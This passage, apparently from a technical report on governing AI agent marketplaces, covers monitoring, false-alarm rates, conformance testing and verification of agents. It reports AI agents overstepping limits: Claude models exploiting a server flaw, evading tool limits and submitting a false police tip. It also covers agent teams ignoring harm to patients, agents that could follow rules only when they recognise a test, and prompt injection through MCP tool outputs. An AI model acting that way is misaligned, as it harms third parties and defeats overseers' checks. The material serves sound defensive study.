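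Even perfect records don't show what caused an agent's misconduct. An agent signs its messages with the same valid key whether it is following injected instructions or its owner ordered the fraud, and a thief who copies the key can also sign with it. Agentverse stores secrets such as passwords per account, not per agent, so an attacker who takes over one of an owner's agents might obtain another's credentials, and the signatures could then implicate an agent that did nothing.

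### The effect of free re-registration

A key identifies an agent only as long as the agent keeps using it. Agentverse lets anyone register an agent without permission, and a new key costs almost nothing. If the platform excludes a merchant for taking money without shipping, the merchant can return within minutes under a new address with an empty record. Signed A2A cards don't prevent this, because the merchant can create a new card on another web domain and sign it with another key.

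Let *G* be the merchant's gain from cheating before the platform excludes it, *c* the cost of a new identity, and *L* the profit the merchant loses while the new identity earns trust. For a merchant that cares only about money, exclusion is a deterrent only if

*c* + *L* > *G*.

If registration is free and customers treat newcomers like everyone else, *c* and *L* are both close to zero. The 120 euros kept from a single tent sale then exceed the loss from being excluded.

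A platform can raise *c* by requiring a deposit, or raise *L* by limiting the size of newcomers' orders. Both measures also burden honest newcomers, because the platform can't tell them from returning cheats. Tying each key to a verified person or company makes exclusion much more effective, but it also shuts out owners who can't or won't identify themselves.

Free identities distort reputation in other ways. A merchant can register 50 customers, record fake tent sales to them and collect 50 good ratings, or use the same customers to complain about a rival. Dey and Viradecha cite a count of more than 36,000 agents registered on Agentverse in early 2026, but one owner can hold many registrations.

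### Broken rules and unusual behaviour

A platform can flag an agent for breaking a stated rule or for behaving unusually. A rule-based alarm identifies the rule and the messages that broke it, so the agent's owner can check and dispute the claim. It can also catch a first offence, but it misses harmful conduct that no rule forbids.

Chugh and colleagues tested such conduct by having one agent stall the scheduling of a group meeting. The agent answered every message promptly but always had an excuse. The delays often pushed the meeting past the requested week, because the task didn't specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone it. In some runs, the professor's agent booked the meeting and then cancelled it after the stalling agent objected, so in the record, the professor's agent appeared to have backed out.

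A detector for unusual behaviour compares an agent with its own past or with other agents. It might flag an agent that takes part in far more postponed meetings than the rest. But honest agents can behave unusually too. In the same series of experiments, a professor's agent and a student's agent, both using GPT-5.4, exchanged an average of 162 messages per run about a single meeting because they kept acknowledging each other's messages after booking it. A tent merchant whose orders rise tenfold before a music festival would also look suspicious.

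Some attacks consist of requests that are each proper and ordinary. Chugh and colleagues had several students' agents each ask for a professor's availability on one weekday, so that an adversary could combine the answers into a calendar of the professor's week. A platform could detect this only by comparing requests across agents, and only if it knew that the agents were working for the same person.

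An alarm about unusual behaviour also gives the agent's owner little to dispute, since being different from other agents is not an offence. Such an alarm justifies checking the agent's record, but it is much better to base punishment on a rule the agent has broken.

### Detecting confused agents

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) used an agent's uncertainty as the warning sign. Their rogue agents are mistaken rather than dishonest. All the agents cooperate, but one confused agent can make the whole group fail.

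WhoDunitEnv is a deduction game with two variants. In one, an agent called Accuser has a description of the culprit, and another called Intel has descriptions of ten suspects. Accuser questions Intel and then accuses someone, which ends the game. In the other variant, all agents know the suspects but each has different facts about the culprit. Any of them can make the accusation, so one hasty agent can lose the game for everyone.

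The monitor looks at the probabilities that the agent's language model assigns when it names a suspect. One measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

−Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*. If the model is certain of one suspect, the entropy is 0. If it is torn equally between two, the entropy is 1, and with eight equally likely suspects it is 3. The researchers trained a classifier on 210 games to estimate the chance of success from the entropy, two related statistics and the number of turns so far. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the game started again from the beginning, at most once or twice.

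Depending on the language model, the share of games solved rose by 6.1 to 10.6 percentage points in the first variant and by 4.1 to 7.0 in the second. The largest gain was 17.4 points, with 14 suspects and two restarts. Games took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns on average. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a stock of fish, the survival rate with one model rose from 35% to 55%, but the margins of error were about as large as the gain because there were only 20 games. In the code generation tests that Barbi and colleagues added in the published version, the gain was at most 2.5%.

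The researchers also tried resetting only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm. With Qwen-2.5-72B, this reduced the success rate from 59.8% to 56.6%, whereas restarting the whole game once raised it to 70.1%, probably because the error was often already in the shared conversation. The agent that triggers an alarm is not always the one that caused the problem. If Intel gives a false answer, for example, Accuser may be the one that becomes uncertain.

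A review of 50 alarms found false information in 48% of cases, pointless repeated questions in 16%, an agent that had lost track of its role in 8%, and a forgotten answer in 4%. It found no fault in the remaining 24%.

A marketplace would have difficulty using this monitor. The monitor needs probabilities from inside each agent's language model, which outside developers have no duty to supply. Restarting works for a purchase before the *accept*, but not after the tent has shipped. A merchant's agent that is trying to cheat may also be quite certain about its next step, so the monitor could miss it.

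### Why most flagged agents may be honest

The share of flagged agents that are honest depends heavily on how common rogue agents are. Suppose 20 of a platform's 10,000 agents are rogue, and a detector flags 95% of rogue agents and 1% of honest ones. It would flag 19 of the 20 rogue agents and about 100 of the 9,980 honest ones, so only about 16% of the roughly 119 flagged agents would be rogue.

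In general, if *r* is the share of agents that are rogue, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

P(rogue | flagged) = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

| Situation among 10,000 agents | Rogue agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 rogue, 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 19 | 100 | 16% |
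| Detection rises to 100% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| False alarms fall to 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 5,000 agents are rogue | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal here, but catching a larger share of the rogue agents makes little difference. The last row shows why a detector can do well in a test and poorly on a platform. Developers often test on a set in which about half the cases are bad. A detector that is right 99% of the time on such a set is wrong about most of the agents it flags on the marketplace.

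Real detectors can be much worse. At the error rates Kekatos and colleagues measured for their general rules on AgentDojo, 10,000 runs containing 20 attacks would produce about 2,940 alarms, of which 14 would be for actual attacks.

Repeated checks increase the chance that an honest agent is wrongly flagged. If an honest agent has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each week, its chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. A platform that excludes agents after a single alarm would lose about that share of its honest members within a year.

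A second check on the flagged agents can help. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 18 rogue agents and one honest agent remain, so 95% of those flagged twice are rogue. But two checks that read the same log aren't independent. If the payment service lost the record of a payment, both will flag the customer who made it.

### Why other agents may not report a problem

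When agents trade directly, they see messages that the operator doesn't, so the platform depends partly on their reports. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to check for problems or act on them, even within the same team. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as coders, on the same job.

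One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

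To find the reason, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across all five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. They call the pattern diffusion of responsibility. A coder that has finished its own module tends to ignore a failure elsewhere, explain it away or leave it to another agent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker on the recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model.

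Three remedies did not reliably close the gap: having agents review each other's work, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped partly, and only with some models. The best results came from combining a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder assigned to check the whole system and authorized to change any file.

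These teams consisted only of Claude models working towards a shared goal. Agents on a marketplace have different owners and less reason to help each other. A merchant that reports a fraudulent customer has to collect the evidence itself, while its competitors also benefit. It may prefer to report a competitor falsely. A platform rule requiring every agent to report violations is therefore unlikely to achieve much. A platform would do better to appoint one investigator with access to the logs and the power to suspend agents.

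### Violations that nobody notices for months

Developers can be slow to notice violations by their own agents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and other systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

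In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description in an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had known nothing about it until then, but they still had the submission in their records and could confirm what had happened. A platform that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have confirmed it.

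The case also shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A gap in the instructions counts as a bug, but the model also invented a sighting nobody had asked for. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

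A search of old logs can also miss violations. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a security test. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, but missed a separate batch. A wider search found the January incident after Anthropic had published the other three in July.

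### Warning, quarantine and exclusion

Since an alarm is often false and its cause unclear, a platform needs responses of different severity. A reasonable scheme has three levels.

| Response | Evidence required | Effect on the agent | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An alarm that looks plausible on a second look | None, but the owner receives the rule and the trace | The owner explains or fixes the problem |
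| Quarantine | A confirmed violation, or signs of a takeover in progress | It can't make new deals | The owner shows that the problem is fixed, or a time limit expires |
| Exclusion | Serious or repeated violations that a platform fault can't explain, after the owner has had a chance to respond | Its key no longer gives access | The owner wins an appeal |

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged agent is rogue, *B* the harm prevented by quarantining a rogue agent, and *K* the cost to an honest agent of being quarantined. Quarantine is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*K*. With *p* at 16%, *B* must be more than about 5.25 times *K*. If a day in quarantine costs an honest merchant 100 euros, the platform should impose it only when a rogue merchant would otherwise do more than about 525 euros of damage. Exclusion costs an honest merchant far more, so the platform needs much better evidence to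 impose it.

In a takeover, the platform has to act before it knows the cause. If an agent suddenly starts sending its owner's money to an unknown account, the platform should hold the payments, then find out whether the cause was an injected instruction, a bug or the owner's wishes.

Quarantine shouldn't force an agent to break its existing commitments. A customer's agent that owes 120 euros for a tent must still be able to pay, and a merchant's agent must still be able to ship orders that customers have paid for. If the platform suspects a takeover, a person on the owner's side can confirm each payment or shipment, and the platform should extend the deadlines if this takes time. Before excluding a merchant, the platform must arrange refunds for undelivered orders, perhaps out of the merchant's deposit.

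To appeal, the owner needs the rule, the full trace, the signed messages and the platform's record of its own outages. Someone other than the monitor's operator should decide the appeal, because the monitor or the gate may be at fault. If the customer produces a signed receipt from the payment service for day 30, the platform should correct the log and run the monitor again.

To reverse a decision, the platform has to restore the agent's access, repair its reputation score, and notify the trading partners it had warned. It may also owe compensation for sales that a merchant lost during quarantine. The number of successful appeals gives the platform a rough idea of how often it punishes honest agents, but the count will be too low if registration is free, because some owners will register a new agent instead of appealing.

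## Testing implementations against a published specification

A platform can avoid some disputes by testing agents before it lets them trade. A conformance suite is a program that acts as the agent's trading partner. It sends messages to the running agent and compares the replies with the published specification. It doesn't need access to the agent's code, so customers and competitors can repeat the test.

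Strictly speaking, such a suite tests compliance, because it observes single executions and can't cover every execution the agent's design allows. Its advantage over a monitor is that it can trigger the executions it observes. A monitor can check how a merchant's agent handles a rejected offer only when a customer rejects one, whereas a suite can send the *reject* itself.

### From a "must" to a test

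Technical specifications commonly mark their requirements with keywords. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks one that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. Test suite writers try to include at least one test for every MUST.

For example, an A2A agent must return an error if a client sends a message to a task that has already ended. A test for this could work as follows.

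1. The suite opens a task with a simple request and waits until the agent reports it as *completed*.
2. It sends another message with the same task identifier.
3. It compares the reply with the error in the specification. The agent fails if it carries on with the task, returns a different error or doesn't reply in time.

The test suite needs a time limit for replies, even if the specification doesn't set one. Passing shows only that an agent complied in the cases the suite tested, so an agent that passes might still accept messages to a canceled task if the suite didn't test for that.

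### The official MCP suite

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* tests both servers and clients. To test a server, the suite connects to it as a client, sends requests and checks the responses. To test a client, it starts its own server, launches the client with that server's address and checks what the client sends. Clients time out after 30 seconds by default.

The Model Context Protocol's test suite used to lag behind its specification, so the project now requires a test scenario before a change to the protocol's observable behaviour can become final. A file must list every MUST and SHOULD in the change, each with either the check that tests it or a reason for leaving it out. The suite can't check some requirements, such as those about what a client displays on screen. The rule isn't retroactive, so older parts of the specification may still lack tests. If a test conflicts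 with the specification, the specification prevails.

In May 2026, the Model Context Protocol project merged a set of checks on how clients verify the address of a login service. During login, a client must compare that address, character by character, with the one it recorded earlier. The test returns an address that would match only if the client normalized it first, and the client must reject it to pass. The developers left out checks for two related requirements on the login service itself because the suite couldn't yet run the exchange needed to observe them.

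Most developers implement MCP with an SDK, a software library that handles the protocol for them. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* ranks the official SDKs partly by their test results. Tier 1 requires a 100% pass rate and Tier 2 requires 80%. The rate leaves out experimental features, disputed tests and tests that the suite skips, and it covers only the version of the specification that the SDK targets. For example, the Ruby SDK's first stable release passes every client and server scenario, but the MCP project lists it as implementing only the June and November 2025 revisions, so the score doesn't cover the July 2026 revision.

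Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in August 2026 the PHP SDK passed all 67 of the suite's server tests that counted towards its score, but only 10 of the 50 client tests. The SDK failed 38 of the 39 client tests that concerned login and authorisation.

The PHP developers had listed every login failure in advance as an expected failure. With such a list, the automatic build fails only if an unlisted test fails or a listed one starts to pass. This helps developers notice when a change breaks something. But a platform that accepts a passing build as evidence could admit a client that fails four fifths of the tests, so it should ask for the full results.

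### The A2A compatibility kit

A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)*, written for version 0.3.0 of the protocol, divides its tests into five categories.

| Category | What the tests cover | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Message format, required fields of the Agent Card, sending messages, getting and cancelling tasks | The agent is not A2A compliant |
| Capabilities | Features that the card declares, such as streaming or push notifications | The kit reports false advertising |
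| Transport equivalence | Whether an agent with several transports (ways of carrying messages) behaves the same on each | The test run fails |
| Quality | Simultaneous requests, unusual characters, extreme values | For information only, by default |
| Features | Optional extras | For information only, by default |

The kit reads the Agent Card to decide which tests to run. If the card declares streaming, the agent must pass the streaming tests; otherwise the kit skips them. An agent can improve its result by declaring fewer features, which is reasonable because no client will then rely on the missing ones. However, the labels are more lenient than the categories suggest. An agent can earn "recommended", described in the kit as production-ready, by passing 85% of the capability tests, so it may still advertise a feature that doesn't work.

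A newer version of the kit gives each requirement an identifier. According to A2A Project's *Learn About a Requirement*, the requirements cover the core operations, the data format, streaming, push notifications, Agent Cards, authentication and versions. For many requirements, a general test program sends a sample request over each of the three transports and checks the response. Requirements that involve several operations need separate tests. Only a failed MUST requirement blocks compatibility, and the kit's report shows the result for each requirement on each transport, according to SkillsMP's *run-tck*, a guide for developers using the kit.

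A good test result for an SDK doesn't guarantee the same result for agents built with it. In January, ishymko (2026), a contributor to the A2A Python SDK, added the kit to the SDK's automatic tests. These tests ran against a small agent built only for them, and they covered one transport because the other two still failed.

Two SDKs can also each pass conformance tests but fail to work together, just as two conformant agents can get stuck in a purchase. The A2A Project's Integration Test Kit (*ITK*, 2026) therefore checks whether different SDKs and versions work with each other. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* describes a configurable agent that lets the Java SDK be tested alongside the Python and TypeScript SDKs.

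Neither MCP nor A2A contains rules for a sale, so a marketplace has to write its own test suite for the purchase protocol. The suite would act as the customer, rejecting one offer, paying for another before delivery and paying for a third afterwards. This would also check whether a merchant's agent handles all three cases, since an agent that can't accept payment before delivery would fail.

### MCPGuard and the values nobody tried

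Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, looked for requirements that the official suite misses. If *C* is the set of constraints in the specification and *V* is the set that an SDK enforces, the SDK's conformance gaps are the set

*C* \ *V*,

that is, the constraints in *C* that are missing from *V*. The MCP specification states some constraints in a machine-readable schema and others only in prose, so MCPGuard handles them separately.

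MCPGuard mechanically compares fields in the schema with the corresponding fields in an SDK. For example, a server can send a message requesting text from the client's language model, and that message can include a field called *costPriority*, which expresses how much a low price matters. The schema limits its value to numbers from 0 to 1. MCPGuard records the message type, field, kind of constraint and permitted range, then inspects the corresponding field in the Python SDK, which accepts any decimal number or no value. Because the range limits are missing, MCPGuard records a candidate gap. It makes similar comparisons for required fields, fixed values, lists of permitted values, lengths and formats such as web addresses.

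To check the specification's prose, MCPGuard collects sentences with keywords such as MUST and searches the SDK for functions that mention the same terms. It gives GPT-5.5 one rule and up to 4,000 characters of matching code, and asks three times whether the code omits a necessary check. If most of the answers report a violation, MCPGuard records a candidate violation. One candidate involved a rule that forbids a server to request information from a user in a way the client doesn't support, such as through a web link when the client supports only forms. The SDK's function checked only whether the client accepted requests for user information at all.

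MCPGuard then tests the candidates by running code. For *costPriority*, it creates a message with the value 1001. The Python SDK accepts the message, which confirms the gap, while the TypeScript SDK enforces the limit. For a prose rule, MCPGuard rereads the surrounding code and, where possible, sets up a client and server to attempt the forbidden exchange. This step refuted one candidate in which the SDK seemed to accept requests before the opening handshake. The function the language model had read contained no check, but another part of the SDK rejected the request.

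| Type of constraint | Python: candidates | Python: confirmed | TypeScript: candidates | TypeScript: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 26 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| Prose | 21 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 13 | 36 | 19 |

Of the 39 candidates from the language model, 5 survived, compared with 27 of the 44 from the mechanical comparison. A platform that used a language model to audit code without running it would mostly report gaps that don't exist.

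The SDKs' developers reproduced and confirmed the findings. MCPGuard may well have missed others, because it found matching code for only about 70% of the 485 prose rules and skipped the rest, and the language model may have overlooked gaps in the code it did read. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) presents another tool that compares MCP's rules with the code of several SDKs. The Python SDK's maintainers acknowledged 15 of the 20 issues that the researchers initially reported.

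Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official suite and had no failures in the required tests of a third-party suite. These suites mainly send correct messages, so they don't show whether an SDK also accepts incorrect ones. A tester who tries to send a malformed value may be unable to, because a client built on the same SDK can block it. Sun and colleagues avoided this by writing the raw messages themselves.

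They also sent malformed values to public MCP servers written in TypeScript, from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 servers that completed the opening handshake accepted a malformed website address and a malformed icon address. In a third test, the client asked for a resource with a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that supported resource requests, 15 rejected the request, five looked for the resource and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request. Some developers had evidently added checks that the SDK lacked.

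An incorrect icon address does no harm by itself, but it becomes a problem if later code displays or opens it without checking it. Sun and colleagues did not try to cause damage this way. In a marketplace, a similar error might be an order for minus three tents. If the merchant's agent accepts the order and calculates the total, the merchant could owe the customer 360 euros. A test suite for purchases should therefore include orders that a correct agent must refuse.

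### AgentRFC and sequences of steps

A single message can contain a wrong value, but other faults appear only after a particular sequence of messages. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses model checking to find such sequences. A model checker is a program that explores the states of a model, looking for one that breaks a stated rule.

1. People and extraction tools collect the rules from a protocol's documents and record who each rule applies to and whether it is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY.
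2. A compiler turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its states and the steps between them. The model separates steps in the protocol from outside events, such as an expiring password, and from an attacker's actions.
3. The model checker searches for a state that breaks a security principle. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead there, which form a counterexample.
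4. An adapter translates these steps into real calls to an SDK and checks whether the same thing happens.

One principle is that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. If O(*A*) is the set of permissions that agent *A* originally received and D(*A*, *B*) is the set it passes to agent *B*, then

D(*A*, *B*) ⊆ O(*A*).

The checker found a sequence in the model of A2A in which one agent gives another a permission, and the second agent passes on a broader permission than it received. For example, an agent with a budget of 200 euros might let a helper spend 500.

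A2A has no rule about the scope of delegation, so a failure involving that scope doesn't show that an agent violated A2A. Zheng and Zhang chose 11 principles that they think every agent protocol should satisfy, and labeled each failure by its basis in the specification. Only failing a MUST requirement counts as non-conformance. They found 33 violations across five protocols, but many of these are gaps in the specifications rather than mistakes by the SDKs' developers.

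The 42 tests covered SDKs and official example servers, and testing was still under way at publication. The models contained only two or three agents and two capabilities. A counterexample found in such a small model is valid, but finding none doesn't rule out a fault that needs more agents.

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method a few months later. Of 55 combinations of a protocol and a check, 35 produced a finding, 10 passed and 10 didn't apply. The team's 80 implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings. The other 23 remain findings about the specifications or their models.

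Their clearest case of non-conformance concerns a rule that MCP servers must sanitise what their tools return, including by removing hidden instructions to the language model. The Python SDK passed on all five malicious texts unchanged. A server's developer could still add a filter, but the three official example servers the team tested had none and let through all 11 malicious inputs. It is also unclear what would count as successful sanitising, since nobody has a reliable test for whether an ordinary English sentence will act as an instruction.

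Protocols can also fail in combination. Suppose an agent uses one MCP server to fetch web pages and another to read files. A hidden instruction on a page makes the agent read a private file and send it to the attacker through the first server. Each server has worked as intended, so testing them one at a time reveals no fault. Zheng and colleagues built models of eight such combinations, in which 30 of 43 security requirements failed. Only nine of their 80 tests covered combinations, and four of those inspected source code without running it, so most of these failures are still only predicted by the models.

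### AgentTrust and the skills on the card

Conformance suites test the form and order of messages, but a customer also wants to know whether an agent can do what its Agent Card describes. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that generates test questions from the card. The example agent's only skill is looking up the current weather in cities.

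| Type of question | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Within the declared skill | What's the weather in Paris? | The agent calls its weather tool and answers |
| Outside it | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow at 2 pm | The agent refuses and calls no tool |
| Just outside it | How much snow did Boston get last winter? | The agent refuses and calls no tool |

According to Red Hat, violations cluster around questions of the last kind, because they share words with the agent's real skill.

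AgentTrust evaluates the agent's answer and, if the developer provides access, a record of the tools the agent used. A language model gives the answer a score from 0 to 1. If the agent used one of its declared tools for a question outside its skill, AgentTrust halves that score. If it used a tool that doesn't match any skill on its card, AgentTrust sets the agent's entire trust score to zero.

The record of which tools an agent used can reveal behaviour that doesn't show in its answers. An agent may refuse to schedule a meeting after opening the user's calendar. It may also answer a question about today's weather from its language model's general knowledge, without looking anything up. AgentTrust detects this by comparing the answer with the agent's usual behaviour on similar questions. It might miss an agent that never looks anything up, because skipping the lookup is that agent's usual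 behaviour.

On an open platform, the developer controls the record and can leave things out. Without the record, AgentTrust relies entirely on a language model to grade the agent's answers. Red Hat warns that this model may share the tested agent's weaknesses or wrongly approve answers designed to please it, and Red Hat's announcement gives no error rates. AgentTrust also tests agents only with single questions. It could check that a tent merchant's agent offers tents and refuses to sell medicine, but it could not check whether the agent delivers after payment, because that requires a complete purchase.

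### Agents that change after the test

A test result applies to the agent as it was when tested. *Compatibility at a Cost* counts five substantive versions of the MCP specification within about a year. Sun and colleagues finished their experiments on July 10, 2026, less than three weeks before the July revision removed the opening handshake they had used to test the public servers.

*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* warns that a server upgraded to version 1.0 will lock out older clients unless its developer enables compatibility with version 0.3. The server might therefore pass every test for the new version while customers with older clients can no longer place orders.

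Test reports should identify exactly what was tested. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, calls for recording the exact versions of the SDK code and protocol data types, the test inputs, the address of the tested service and a digest of its responses. It also warns that one successful request doesn't prove permanent compatibility. The developers of a small MCP server follow a similar practice in *Conformance evidence*. They fingerprint the code, settings and tests, and they reran the conformance tests for version 0.10.0 instead of reusing the results from 0.9.0.

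The behaviour of an agent that runs on a language model depends on the model, the instructions, the agent's memory and the tools it can reach as well as its code, so a fingerprint of the code is not enough. The model's provider may update the model while the agent's code stays the same. A platform could require a new test after each of these changes, but it normally can't see them, so it would have to rely on the developer to report them. Regular retesting limits how long an unreported change can go unnoticed. The official MCP tiers also allow some delay, since an SDK can be demoted only after a test has failed continuously for four weeks.

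Even an unchanged agent may respond differently to the same message. Repeating each test helps, but a series of passes only gives a statistical upper bound on the agent's failure rate.

### Agents that recognise the test

Some test suites are easy for the software under test to recognise. The MCP suite passes the name of the test scenario to the client it is testing. The A2A kit for version 0.3.0 requires an agent to keep a task running for at least four seconds, at the default setting, if the message identifier starts with "test-resubscribe-message-id". This gives the kit time to disconnect and reconnect. Such signals make testing easier, but a dishonest developer could write an agent that follows the rules only when it detects one.

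A platform's own test suite could use ordinary identifiers, but test purchases are hard to disguise as real ones. A merchant won't ship hundreds of real tents for a test, so the suite would probably use a test mode with fake money and addresses. The merchant's agent has to recognize this mode to avoid sending out the goods, so the test would show how the agent behaves when nothing is at stake.

The operator can also make unannounced test purchases. For example, it can order a 120-euro tent through an ordinary customer account. This is slow, and the operator must use new accounts and addresses so that merchants don't recognise them, but an employee can open the parcel and check that it contains a tent.

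A test purchase of one tent would still miss a merchant's agent that cheats only on orders above 5,000 euros. The operator could place a few larger orders, but it would have to guess which amount, product or type of customer triggers the fraud. If it could read the agent's code, it could search for the condition directly.

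## Proving properties of agent code before admission

A static checker analyzes every branch of a program without running it, so it can find the merchant's hidden condition on orders above 5,000 euros without anyone placing such an order. If it finds no violation on any branch, it can establish that the program conforms, which no number of test purchases can do.

### From code to a proof or a counterexample

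The following program acts as the customer in the tent purchase. Its owner won't pay more than 150 euros and has told the developer that the program must not pay merchants abroad.

```
1  send request(order 17, tent)
2  receive offer(order 17, price)
3  if price > 150: send reject(order 17), stop
4  send accept(order 17)
5  receive goods(order 17)
6  if the merchant is domestic: send payment(order 17, price)
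7  stop
```

A checker could examine it in three steps.

1. It builds a model of the program, in this case a graph with a node for each line and an edge for each possible next step. It doesn't know the price or the merchant's country, so it follows both branches at lines 3 and 6.
2. It walks through the graph while keeping the protocol's record of commitments. At each point it stores a pair, consisting of the current line and what the customer owes, and checks that the customer's role permits the next message.
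3. If a path breaks the role's rules, the checker returns that path as a counterexample. If it has explored every reachable pair and found no such path, it has proved that the model conforms.

| Path through the program | Messages | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Price above 150 euros | *request*, *offer*, *reject* | None |
| Price up to 150 euros, domestic merchant | *request*, *offer*, *accept*, *goods*, *payment* | None |
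| Price up to 150 euros, foreign merchant | *request*, *offer*, *accept*, *goods* | The price |

The counterexample is the path with the foreign merchant, which points the developer to line 6. This customer would have passed a test suite that used only domestic merchants. If the developer deletes the condition in line 6, the two remaining paths both end without a debt.

An agent that keeps buying tents has infinitely many executions. The checker can still finish if the model has finitely many pairs, because it stops once it finds no new pairs.

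### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. It shows that no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have the behaviour or none do.

No checker can always tell whether a customer program will pay. The customer program could be changed to run any other program *Q* after it receives the goods and before it pays. It would then pay only if *Q* finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such customers pay could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

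A platform that admits agents written in a general-purpose language such as Python therefore can't have a checker that accepts every conforming agent, rejects every other agent and always gives an answer. Under the theorem, it is still possible to prove that a particular program conforms, as with the corrected customer above, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know".

### Ways around the theorem

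A platform can restrict the language developers use to write agents. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) presents MABLE, an agent language whose compiler translates programs into input for SPIN, an existing model checker. Every MABLE agent has data structures for its beliefs, desires and intentions, so SPIN can check whether its messages meet a standard defined in those terms. This avoids the problem Wooldridge raised in 1999, but only for agents written in MABLE.

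MABLE programs are severely restricted. Wooldridge and colleagues considered adding features like those of Java but left them out because the models would probably have become too large to check. A MABLE program also can't take input from outside while it runs, so to check a customer agent, the developer has to write the merchant as another agent in the same system. The proof then covers only merchants that behave like that one.

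Another option is to reduce an ordinary program to a finite model. A price stored as a 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, but the customer program only distinguishes prices up to 150 euros from higher ones. A model with those two cases is enough to check whether the customer pays.

The checker can also approximate by using a model that contains every real execution and some impossible ones. It then never accepts a bad agent but may reject a good one. Suppose line 6 instead reads "if price ≤ 150: send payment". This customer always pays, since it has already rejected higher prices at line 3. But a checker that stops tracking the price after line 3 will follow both branches at line 6 and report an unpaid debt that can't occur.

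Linux uses a system called eBPF to load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A verifier checks each program first, but it rejects some safe ones because its approximations are too coarse. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, gives an example in which a number can only be 0 or −134, but the verifier still explores a branch that requires it to be −136. It finds an error there and rejects the program.

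Sun proposed that the verifier send such cases to a solver outside the kernel. The solver, which has over 500,000 lines of code, looks for a proof that the branch is unreachable, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel validates the proof. The kernel doesn't have to trust the solver, because a wrong proof fails the check. With this change, the verifier could accept 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The largest proofs took up to about three seconds to check.

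### Proof-carrying code

In proof-carrying code, the developer does the hard part, finding a proof that the program has the required properties, and the recipient only has to check it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presented the method as a way for an operating system to run programs from untrusted sources. *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998) applied it to mobile agents, where the properties to prove included limits on data access and resource use.

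The method, as described by Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, has four steps.

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It lists the permitted operations, what must be true before each one, and what must be true when the program starts and ends.
2. The developer's tools compute a logical statement from the program and the policy, called the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy. The developer proves it and sends the proof with the program.
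3. The recipient computes the verification condition again from the program it has received and checks that the proof proves exactly this statement.
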